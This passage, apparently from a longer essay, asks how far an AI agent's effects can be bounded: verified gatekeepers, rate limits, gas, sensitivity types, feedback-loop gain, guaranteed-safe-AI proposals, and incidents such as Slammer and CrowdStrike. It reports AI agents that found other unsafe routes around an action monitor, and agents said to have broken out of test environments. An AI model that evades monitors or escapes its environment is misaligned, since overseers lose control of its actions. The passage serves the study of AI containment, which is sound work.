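*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014) explains that one small process can simulate one square of a Turing machine's tape, so a crowd of N processes can simulate a machine that uses N squares. For any particular N, a finite search can determine whether the crowd ever reaches a forbidden state, which here represents halting. But if the Turing machine halts, it has used only finitely many squares, so a large enough crowd will simulate the whole run. Proving that no crowd of any size reaches the forbidden state therefore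 requires proving that the machine never halts.

An unknown number of machines doesn't always make the problem harder. Some kinds of system have a *cut-off*, a number of processes such that checking a property for systems up to that size is enough to prove it for all larger ones. *Checking Presence Reachability Properties on Parameterized Shared-Memory Systems* (2023) points out that proving a property for every number of processes is sometimes easier than proving it for one fixed number, and that one problem becomes decidable only when the number is left open. Results in this area depend on how the processes communicate, and they mostly apply to processes that all run the same small program, which doesn't describe the internet well.

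The number of machines in the world is still finite, so recruitment must end somewhere. Any program on an open network is therefore bounded by the total capacity of the machines it might reach. Call this bound K, measured over a fixed period such as a day. At 10²¹ operations per second, the world's computers perform fewer than 10²⁶ a day, so if every operation could cause one pulse, we could set K at 10²⁶ pulses.

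Such a ceiling, K, does very little to make a resource cap useful. The guarantee effects ≤ G × R is useful because a smaller budget R lowers the largest possible effect, but the ceiling is the same whether the agent may send one message or a million. The ceiling does imply a gain bound, because if the smallest input is one bit, G = K is valid for every input. But for an agent that may send 1,000 bits, this bound guarantees only that effects are at most 1,000 × K, which is a thousand times weaker than the ceiling itself.

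The match from the introduction has a ceiling of the same kind, since it cannot burn more oil than the depot contains. That ceiling helps the owner only if losing the whole depot would be acceptable. A ceiling gives protection when the loss of everything within the agent's reach would be acceptable, as with the 500 sheets in a printer's tray.

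## The reply that an environment can be restricted until a bound is provable

An engineer can restrict an environment by connecting an agent only to systems whose gain has a provable bound. The impossibility proofs don't rule this out, because they concern methods that must judge every possible system and machines that run any program sent to them. Most such restrictions remove some of the freedom that makes a computer general-purpose.

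### Admitting only what can be checked

Pérez-Acle, who proved that no rulebook can certify every safe program, also worked out what a gatekeeper can still do. The *admission theorem* uses three sets of programs. P contains every program that complies with the rule. O is the part of P that the gatekeeper has a duty to admit, and A is what the gatekeeper actually admits. The gatekeeper succeeds if

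O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A includes everything in O and nothing outside P. A gatekeeper that always answers can achieve this exactly when some decidable set lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, a procedure that can eventually confirm every member of A is enough.

If the gatekeeper has to admit every compliant program, O equals P, so A must equal P too, and the impossibility results apply again. A smaller O can make the task trivial. In Pérez-Acle's example, the gatekeeper only has to admit two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. It can recognise these from their text and reject everything else.

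Linux uses a gatekeeper of this kind for eBPF, a feature that lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system. A verifier rejects any program that it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. *Proof-carrying code* instead requires the sender to supply a proof with each program, so the receiver only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems on the same principle. A developer starts with a few components that provably have some desired property and a few ways of combining them that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property, so nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary AI has it.

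Their main example of such a property is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so a finite stack of layers always finishes. If a network's input has L bits, someone could in principle check its behaviour on all 2ᴸ inputs. It takes less computation to run a second program, the judge, on each output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any system that halts, as long as someone can write the judge.

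Melo and colleagues point out that an agent can break this guarantee because it runs a network repeatedly, with each output affecting the next input. The sequence of runs might never end, even though each run halts, and a judge that approves outputs one at a time has not approved the sequence. They suggest a counter that stops the whole agent after a fixed number of steps.

Gain has a similar problem. Two components that each have a gain of at most 10 can have a gain of 100 when connected in a row. If each component has some finite gain bound, a chain of them also has one, but a loop of them may not.

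### Rate limits, gas and programs that always halt

A rate limiter sits between a program and an actuator and limits how many actions per second get through. A fixed rate caps output at the same level however little the agent puts in. A limiter can also bound the gain if it ties the allowance to the input. Suppose each incoming request earns ten tokens and each outgoing message uses one. Then any program behind the limiter can send at most ten messages per request on average. The proof only has to cover the limiter, which needs little more than a counter, so the program can be arbitrarily complicated.

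This is possible because the limiter doesn't predict what the program will do. As Pérez-Acle notes, a monitor that intercepts forbidden operations changes the program's execution, so it doesn't need to classify the program beforehand. But the limiter may interrupt a job halfway, for example after a payment is made but before the receipt is issued.

A time budget limits computation itself. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs submitted by the public, charges for computation in units called gas. The sender decides how much gas to buy for a transaction. If the gas runs out, the network stops the program and undoes its changes.

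Gas fixes a weakness in caps that limit only message length. The five-state Busy Beaver champion fits in 50 bits, but if each step cost one unit of gas, running it would cost more than 47 million units. If each message sent also costs at least one unit, an agent that can buy R units can cause at most R messages within the system. Gas doesn't limit effects outside the system, because a program outside Ethereum can read a transaction's result and react to it at no cost to the sender.

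Another option is a programming language in which every program halts. A simple way to design one is to allow only loops of the form "repeat N times", where the program fixes N before the loop begins. Halting alone does not keep the gain small. The following program always halts:

1. Read a number N, and set k to 1.
2. Repeat N times: double k.
3. Send k messages.

If the input is 100, the program sends about 1.3 × 10³⁰ messages. A stricter language would require the programmer to write the number of repetitions into the program. The body of a 50-repetition loop inside a 10-repetition loop then runs 500 times, and a compiler can calculate the maximum for any program by multiplication. But that language could not process lists of arbitrary length. A payroll program needs one loop over the employee records, with a fixed amount of work for each record. This keeps the gain per record constant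 as the file grows.

A language in which every program halts also cannot, under ordinary conditions, express an interpreter for all of its own programs, so it lacks the ability that makes a machine universal. If it could express one, a program could use the interpreter to find its own return value and then return that number plus one, which is a contradiction.

### Sensitivity and continuity

Types in a programming language are labels, such as "number" or "text", that a compiler checks before a program runs. In *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (2010), Jason Reed and Benjamin Pierce designed types that also record how strongly a program's output depends on its input. A function is *c-sensitive* if any change to its input changes its output by at most c times as much, which is much the same condition as K-robustness for transducers.

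Reed and Pierce wanted to publish statistics without revealing facts about individuals. The sensitivity of a statistic determines how much random noise is needed to hide one person's contribution. When the output is a count of messages, sensitivity also bounds how much an agent's changes to the input can be amplified.

The type checker mostly works by counting how often a program uses its input. *Contextual Linear Types for Differential Privacy* (2020) gives the example of x + x, which is 2-sensitive because it uses x twice. Passing the result to a 10-sensitive function gives a sensitivity of 20. *Arbitrary Functors as Modalities in a Linear Calculus* (2026) explains that a function with a sensitivity of 0 ignores its input, as long as a distance of 0 always means that two things are equal. The 2020 system also records how much each function's argument may vary and rejects any call that might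 exceed that limit, which resembles a resource cap on each function.

Such a checker is sound but incomplete. The expression x − x is always zero, so its true sensitivity is 0, but counting the uses of x gives 2. The owner gets a valid bound that is looser than necessary.

Some programs have no finite sensitivity because their output jumps. Suppose a program sends nothing while a sensor reads below 100, and 1,000 messages once it reads 100 or more. A change from 99.999 to 100 causes 1,000 messages, which is a gain of one million. The gain grows without limit as the change across the threshold shrinks.

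In *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (2010), Swarat Chaudhuri, Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman developed rules for proving that a program has no such jumps. Henzinger and colleagues say the method formalises the usual mathematical definition of continuity. For any tolerance ε, however small, there must be a δ such that changing the input by less than δ changes the output by less than ε.

The main difficulty is programs that choose between two branches. Such a program is safe if both branches give the same result at the boundary. For example, a worker might earn $20 an hour for up to 40 hours and $30 for each hour after that. Both rules give $800 at exactly 40 hours, so total pay does not jump there.

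A continuous function can still have unbounded gain. The square root function is continuous, but raising its input from 0 to 0.000001 raises its output by a thousand times as much, from 0 to 0.001, and this ratio grows without bound as the input shrinks. A follow-up, *Proving Programs Robust* (2011), therefore proves the stronger property of K-robustness. In the overtime example, K is $30 per hour. Henzinger and colleagues note that this analysis handles lists of numbers only if their length never changes, so it wouldn't cover an agent that adds new records to a file.

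### Isolation and the cost of proof

A bound on one component means little if that component can affect others by a route the proof doesn't cover. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls which programs can reach which memory and devices. seL4 is a very small kernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its code meets its specification. Later proofs showed that a program can change another's data only if the system's configuration allows it. The rules for access rights used in these proofs descend from the take-grant model. If no chain of rights leads from an agent to an actuator, the agent's gain through that actuator is zero. Isolation does not limit the effects of messages that pass through a connection that does exist.

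Defense One (2025) reports that expert teams failed to compromise a quadcopter's verified flight software in a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to a presentation by the research institute SRI International (2025), engineers now verify separation kernels, which keep programs in separate compartments, almost routinely.

Cost used to be the main reason for not proving more, but AI has reduced it sharply. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents in *AlphaProof Code* (2026) to prove the main security properties of the machine code of the library behind the Signal messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a small program checked.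 *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist, working with many AI agents, verified a complete system in five weeks, from an application down to the chip design.

None of these projects proved a gain bound, but they make it much less plausible that proofs about ordinary software are too much work to attempt. An owner who wants to connect an agent to a payment system can reasonably ask for a proven gain bound.

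### Chains, branches and loops

Bounds on separate components are useful only if they can be combined. When components form a chain, their gains multiply. Suppose an agent sends 100 requests a day, each request starts at most 10 jobs, and each job sends at most 50 messages. The gain is at most 10 × 50 = 500 messages per request, or 50,000 messages a day. If each request also goes to a second service that sends 20 messages, the gains of the two branches add, for a total of at most 520 messages per request.

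Loops are more dangerous. Suppose there is no second service, but each message has a 0.001 chance of causing a new request, perhaps because a recipient replies to it. Each request leads to 500 messages, and so to 0.5 new requests on average. This is the *loop gain*, the average number of new inputs that one input causes after passing once round the loop. The original 100 requests cause 50 more, those cause 25 more, and so on:

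100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 200 requests

The expected total doubles to 100,000 messages. If the chance is 0.002 instead, the loop gain is 1. Every round adds 100 requests on average, so the expected total is infinite.

| Chance that a message causes a request | Loop gain | Expected requests | Expected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 200 | 100,000 |
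| 0.0018 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.00198 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 0.002 | 1 | No finite value | No finite value |

A measurement isn't much help close to the threshold. A chance of 0.0019 would produce about 95 new requests from 50,000 messages, and a chance of 0.002 would produce about 100. Random variation of about ten in either direction is normal, so a day's records could not reliably distinguish an expected total of a million messages from one with no limit.

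Control engineers use a general version of this calculation, the *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames developed in the 1960s. Let u be the size of the outside input and y the size of the output. Suppose the forward part of the system has a gain of at most g, and the return path sends back at most h for each unit of output. Then

y ≤ g × (u + h × y)

If the loop gain g × h is below 1, rearranging gives

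y ≤ g × u ÷ (1 − g × h)

In the example, g is 500, h is 0.001 and u is 100, which gives 100,000 again. The rearrangement assumes that y is finite, so the proof applies it to the output up to each moment and shows that the same limit holds at every moment.

A system with a loop gain above 1 can still be stable. Many amplifiers work with loop gains in the thousands because the returning signal opposes the input and partly cancels it. The theorem uses only the sizes of signals, so it can't be used to prove that such a design is stable. Messages and requests don't cancel each other out, so the threshold of 1 matters for them.

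Checking each loop separately isn't enough either. Suppose that for every request it handles, each of two services sends, on average, 0.5 new requests to itself and 0.6 to the other. Each service's own loop has a gain of 0.5, and the loop through both has a gain of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But every request causes 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 new ones, so the traffic grows by 10% per round.

These figures are also averages, whereas a gain bound has to hold for every input. An agent might learn which messages provoke the most replies and send only those, which would raise the chance above 0.001. In the worst case, every message causes a request and the loop gain is 500. The designer can prevent this with a limiter on the return path that accepts at most one new request for every 1,000 messages. The total then cannot exceed 200 requests, whichever messages the agent sends.

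### Guaranteed safe AI

These methods all bound effects inside machines or networks. Limiting harm in the outside world also requires a description of that world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to. A gain bound could serve as the specification.

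World models can range from a learned simulator that nobody understands to a model proved consistent with the laws of physics, and one system can mix several kinds. People are too complicated to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling them as a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set.

Modelling the environment as a set of possible behaviours is sound, but it makes gain bounds hard to prove. If the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, it includes starting a program that sends messages forever, so no finite bound exists. The same is true of an unknown computer on the internet. To get a finite bound, the modeller has to assume that some behaviours won't happen, and the guarantee depends on that assumption.

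Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model in several ways, one of which is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a proof of safety within the model implies that the real system is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000, so long-term guarantees need extremely accurate models.

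They also argue that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough world model should be possible too. This is reasonable for plans that depend on many steps going right, but less convincing for amplification, because someone can start a forest fire without being able to predict how far it will spread.

Finally, they point out that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write a model down, but the model could still be inaccurate.

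Critics also doubt the comparison with ordinary engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that structural engineers use their models to estimate forces and tolerances, while guaranteed safe AI has the much more ambitious goal of strong proofs about a formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept bounds on probability, so the two sides disagree less than it may seem. But unlike a bridge, a system connected to a capable agent might face an opponent that searches for the one condition that will make it fail.

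Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple originally led. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would no longer train specialised AI systems, because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

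The Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. In May 2026 its new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the total budget as £59 million and lists cybersecurity as open for new proposals. For now, the programme is therefore focusing on software and networks, where gain bounds are easiest to prove, and a world model that includes people and the economy remains a distant goal.

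### Components that turn out to be programmable

An engineer who restricts an environment has to know which components can run programs, and this is easy to get wrong. In 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, analysed an iPhone attack that arrived as an image file. The file used JBIG2, an old format for compressing scanned pages, which can combine pieces of an image using logical operations such as AND and XOR. A bug let the file apply these operations to memory outside the image. The attackers used more than 70,000 of them to build a small computer inside the image decoder, with registers and an adder, and ran the next stage of the attack on it.

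Forbidding new programs doesn't prevent arbitrary computation. Hovav Shacham showed in 2007 that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory may not need to add any code. The attacker can string together short fragments of the existing instructions, and a large enough program contains enough fragments to perform any computation.

These cases are strong evidence against judging a component by how simple it looks, but much weaker evidence against relying on proofs. Both attacks depend on memory errors, which a proof about the actual code can rule out. A component can also be programmable by accident and still have a small gain. The JBIG2 computer ran during a single pass through the file, so the file's length limited how many operations it could perform. A designer should therefore prove a limit on steps and actions for every possible input rather than rely on the claim that an input is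 "only data".

Proofs about code still assume that the hardware works as described. In an effect called Rowhammer, repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row, which is impossible in the usual mathematical model of memory. The Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. That is far fewer than 6.5 million, but an error in those lines could make the conclusion wrong even if every step of the proof is valid.

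### Connections and people outside the model

A proved bound can fail if the proof leaves out a connection. In the worked example, suppose someone has proved that at most one message in 1,000 causes a new request, which makes the loop gain 0.5. They overlooked a backup service that also reads the messages and generates requests at the same rate. The true loop gain is therefore 1, and the expected total has no limit. The proof still holds for the system it describes, which doesn't include the backup service.

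Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model and specification. In their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that on one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of plain-language planning problems into a formal language. A proof based on an incorrect translation can be valid but not apply to the original problem.

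Assuming isolation without checking it is especially risky. In November 2026, the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Environments also change after the proof is finished. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, used a Gödel-style proof to argue for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. For gain, that would mean looking for new connections as well as checking old ones.

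People are connections too, and the least predictable ones. A clerk who reads a message may ignore it, forward it to 1,000 colleagues, or install the program attached to it, and no type system covers what the clerk does. The owner can still prove a bound on how many messages reach people and limit what those people can do in response, for example by requiring two signatures for any payment above $1,000. But a bound of 100 short messages a day doesn't bound the money lost, because one persuasive message to a finance director could cause a larger loss than a million advertisements.

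### What restriction costs

Refusing every unproved system excludes some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured this loss for very simple models with three to five states. A crude list that admits only models with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe three-state models, but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. Better methods lose less. On 483,641 short programs, a combination of sound checks certified 98.2% for the same rule.

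Agents may lose more than that. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that carry out customer transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and rates the evidence as very uncertain because it comes from a single study. One would still expect this result from a monitor that checks actions one at a time, without any proof that covers the agent's remaining options.

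Such restrictions are easiest to accept when the agent's job is narrow. A payroll agent needs only a few operations, so its owner can feasibly prove a bound for each and block the rest. A research assistant that has to install software, write to strangers and run its own programs needs many of the operations that a provable bound would forbid. Its owner can restrict their own machines, but the agent's messages reach machines whose owners have accepted no restrictions.

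## How large amplification has been in real networks, and what ended it

Researchers have measured how strongly some machines on the open internet amplify what they receive, and a few well-documented incidents show how large an effect one small input can have. Two projects from 2026 also provide figures for a more useful kind of amplification, in which a team of AI agents does a large amount of work in response to a short instruction.

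### Firewalls that answer too much

In a reflection attack, the attacker sends a request with a forged return address, so that the reply goes to a victim. If the reply is larger than the request, the machine that sends it amplifies the attack. The gain is the bytes the victim receives divided by the bytes the attacker sends. *Weaponizing Middleboxes for TCP Reflected Amplification* (Bock, Alaraj and colleagues, 2021) cites gains of up to 557 for internet time servers and 51,000 for misconfigured Memcached servers, which store frequently used data for websites. In 2018, attackers used Memcached servers to send the software site GitHub up to 1.35 terabits per second. At a gain of 51,000, an attacker could cause that much traffic by sending about 26 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage.

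Bock and colleagues looked for the same effect in firewalls and other middleboxes. Many firewalls answer a request for a forbidden website with a page explaining that the site is blocked. An ordinary web server would exchange opening messages with the sender before sending a page, which is practically impossible if the return address is forged. But firewalls often see traffic in only one direction, so many respond even when part of the exchange is missing.

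In April 2020, the researchers sent probes across the whole IPv4 internet, which has about 4.3 billion addresses, and found 386,187 addresses with a gain of at least 100. Most national censorship systems had gains below 4. China's typically returned 162 bytes for a 149-byte probe, a gain of about 1.1.

Routing loops caused some of the largest gains. In a routing loop, misconfigured routers pass a packet in a circle. Every packet carries a counter that starts at 255 or less, and each router should lower it by one and discard the packet when it reaches zero. The counter is a resource cap that limits how many steps the packet can take. If the loop includes a firewall, the firewall may send its page again each time the packet passes. One such loop was 13 steps from the researchers, so a packet that started at 255 had 242 steps left and triggered 242 copies of the page.

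This cap works only if the routers enforce it. Nineteen addresses sent data continuously, and Bock and colleagues suspect the cause was loops in which no device lowers the counter. Each trip round such a loop leads to exactly one more, so the loop gain is 1.

They tested one of these addresses, in the network of a Russian internet provider, from two locations. When the second location sent its probe, each location began to receive half of the bandwidth, which suggests the traffic was already filling the link. Sending the other end messages to stop had no effect. The traffic lasted about six days at one location and 22 hours at the other, and probably ended when the loop dropped a packet. At one megabit per second, for example, six days of traffic would come to about 65 gigabytes, an amplification of more than 400 million times.

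In other cases, the victim's own replies kept the traffic going. A computer that receives an unexpected packet normally replies with a request to end the connection. At nearly 15,000 addresses, something answered that request with another packet, which prompted another request, and so on until a packet was lost.

Six of the 19 addresses that sent continuously were in China and returned the pattern typical of the country's censorship firewall. A gain bound of 2 might have been correct for that firewall on its own, but it would not have predicted how much the firewall could amplify traffic inside a loop.

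No single patch could fix the problem, because it affects products from many manufacturers. Bock and colleagues warned emergency response teams in eleven countries and several manufacturers, and published scripts for testing devices. They recommended that firewalls block only requests from inside their own networks, and that responses be smaller than the requests that trigger them. Smaller responses bring the gain below 1 for a single pass, but in an endless loop the total would still grow without limit, so network operators also need to fix the routing. The counts date from 2020, and it is unclear how many of the devices their owners have repaired since.

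### The Slammer worm

Slammer, which spread in January 2003, was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A firewall in a loop repeats a response that its manufacturer chose, but Slammer ran its own code on other computers by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It was 376 bytes long, or 404 with addressing information, so it fitted into a single packet. Any vulnerable server that received the packet began sending copies to other addresses as fast as its connection allowed.

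According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), a preliminary analysis, the number of machines infected by the worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds. After about three minutes, the worm was trying more than 55 million addresses per second, and growth slowed because parts of the network had no bandwidth left. It infected at least 75,000 machines. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

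Measured in packets, the gain was far larger. At 55 million copies per second, one original packet led to another 3.3 billion every minute. A shortage of bandwidth and uninfected machines stopped the growth, but the infected machines kept sending packets.

A program's size is a poor guide to its effect, as an earlier worm, Code Red, shows. Code Red was about ten times as large as Slammer, and the number of machines it infected took about 37 minutes to double because it waited for a reply from each address before moving on. Yet it infected more than 359,000 machines, probably several times as many as Slammer. Slammer's code made it spread faster, but fewer machines were vulnerable to it, and it infected most of them within minutes.

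Slammer did its damage by sending so much traffic, and contained no instructions to delete or steal anything. New Scientist's *"Slammer" worm chokes the internet* reported that the worm put most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines out of action. An analyst who measured effects only in infected database servers would have missed that outage.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations. The file contained settings for software that customers had already installed, and CrowdStrike's automatic checks had approved the file. The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash mainly to a mismatch between the 21 inputs that the checks were designed for and the 20 that the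 software on customers' computers supplied. Windows crashed when that software tried to read the missing input.

Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike released the update file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. In that time the file disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines. Even if the file had been a full megabyte, it would have disabled more than eight computers per byte.

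Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet loaded it. Many of the others crashed each time they restarted, often before they could download the correction, so people had to repair them one at a time. If each repair took ten minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 1.4 million hours of work. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by the afternoon of 29 July, California time, almost eleven days after the release.

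The effect was limited to CrowdStrike's Windows installations. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file. The company could have counted its Windows installations beforehand, whereas nobody had a list of the machines that Slammer could infect. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in every hundred of these computers and waited to see whether they stayed online, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

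### Teams of AI agents

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One researcher directed dozens of Claude agents, which wrote about 13 million lines in 11 days.

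Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally offered encouragement or commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. If only that line counts as input, the gain is about 13 million.

This calculation leaves out almost everything that made the proof possible. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib, a large library of existing mathematics written in Lean, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. They also relied on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab that tracks which statements depend on which others. The lab's page *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that early attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of these dependencies and duplicated work. Nearly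 the same instruction therefore had very different effects depending on what the agents had to work with.

The agents also produced about six billion tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write, or about 460 tokens for each line of proof. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for a slightly newer model. At that price, the output alone would cost about $240,000. A cap of one million output tokens would have stopped the project almost immediately, while a cap on the length of the instruction would have made no difference.

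A second run made the role of the supply clearer. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens. They had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them, but they started with 60 statements to prove and 47 proved results from the first run. In earlier trials, the agents shared one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of those runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

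Anthropic got past this limit by giving each agent its own virtual machine. The agents had no internet access and could not recruit more machines, so the experimenters set the team's size. The formula for actuators, which assumes a fixed number of machines N, gives a dependable ceiling under these conditions.

Anthropic also used about 950 Claude agents to search DNA databases for unusual enzymes, according to *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a Chinese newspaper report (张, 2026). The search began with a single prompt, lasted 21 hours (nearly 20,000 agent-hours) and used about 210 million tokens. The agents started with almost 200,000 enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, selected about 3,500 candidates, and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a regular pattern of repeated DNA beside an enzyme from a virus. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind much of today's gene editing, but the new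 system's function is still unknown.

Here too, most of the supply existed before anyone wrote the prompt. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a survey of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins, drawn from databases that other researchers had built. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the company had formed a research group that spring, set up its own laboratory, and worked on training Claude in biology. People did the laboratory experiments that followed the search.

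The size of the input is disputed. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports objections from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre called the result essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right, a gain calculated from one prompt is too high.

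### Very large, but finite

| Case | Input | Effect | Supply | What limited or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall in a routing loop, 2020 | Probe of about 149 bytes | Continuous traffic for about six days | Other people's routers, firewalls and links | Link capacity, then probably a dropped packet |
| Slammer, 2003 | One packet of 404 bytes | At least 75,000 infected machines | Vulnerable servers and their connections | Lack of bandwidth and of uninfected machines |
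| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One configuration file | About 8.5 million disabled computers | Customers' computers and CrowdStrike's update service | Withdrawal after 78 minutes, then days of repairs |
| Fermat proof, August 2026 | One-line goal and occasional short comments | 13 million lines of checked proof | Six billion tokens, Mathlib, earlier proofs and Prove2Me | The agents finished the task |
| Fermat proof, second run | 60 statements and 47 proved results | A proof one-seventh as long | 1,000 virtual machines and about two billion tokens | The agents finished the task |
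| Enzyme search, 2026 | One prompt, though the amount of guidance is disputed | 20 candidates from almost 200,000 enzymes | DNA databases and about 210 million tokens | The agents finished the search, and people took over |

The gains in different rows can't be compared because they are in different units, such as lines of proof and disabled computers. But the table shows that very large gains occur in ordinary systems, and that the people involved often had no general limit to rely on beforehand. For example, allowing an unknown program to send just one packet in 2003 could have allowed the Slammer worm to spread.

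None of these effects was unlimited. Even the traffic that Bock and colleagues describe as infinite had a maximum rate, and it stopped in the test they timed. These cases are therefore consistent with the argument that finite hardware limits amplification, but the limits were often too high to protect anyone.

These cases also provide little evidence for the part of the argument that depends on uncomputable functions. The firewalls and the CrowdStrike software ran programs that their makers had installed. Slammer did exploit the fact that a general-purpose computer will run code it receives, but a programmer could see from its 376 bytes that it would keep copying itself, though not how many vulnerable machines existed. In the AI projects, the agents' exact steps were hard to predict, but their operators controlled the supply of machines. In practice, uncertainty about how many machines were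 available mattered more than whether anyone could predict when a program would halt.

These cases are also far from a random sample. CrowdStrike released updates regularly, and an update that works doesn't lead to a root cause analysis. A worm that infects nobody rarely gets a name, and companies are more likely to announce a discovery than a prompt that produced nothing. Anthropic did report its failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, but only while reporting a success. So the table can show that large gains are possible, but not how often they occur.

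The 2020 scan is an exception, because the researchers sent the same probe to every address and counted all the replies. In one run, about 337 million addresses returned 105 gigabytes, or roughly 310 bytes each, an average gain of about 2. Most addresses did not reply, so the researchers received less data than they sent. Only 97,689 addresses had a gain above 100, fewer than one in 3,000 of those that replied. Someone who tested a few hundred of the addresses that replied, chosen at random, would probably have found none with a gain that high and might have concluded that a bound of 100 was safe.

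## Whether an agent can find the inputs with large effects and use others' resources

A gain bound has to cover the input with the largest effect, but an agent can send only the inputs it finds. In the 2020 scan of the internet, finding a large amplifier by choosing addresses at random would have taken thousands of tries. If such inputs are rare enough, a resource cap may protect people even where no gain bound exists.

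### Expected gain

If an electronic vault releases $1 billion to anyone who sends the right 128-bit key, that key has a gain of about $7.8 million per bit, so no smaller number is a valid gain bound. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so an agent that tries a trillion of them at random has only about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of succeeding.

The *expected gain* of a search is the average effect of everything the agent sends, divided by its total size. The average covers whatever the agent doesn't know, such as which key is right. Let G(w, k) be the highest expected gain that any search method can reach with a search budget w, such as a number of tries, and knowledge k. If the agent may send at most R bits, then

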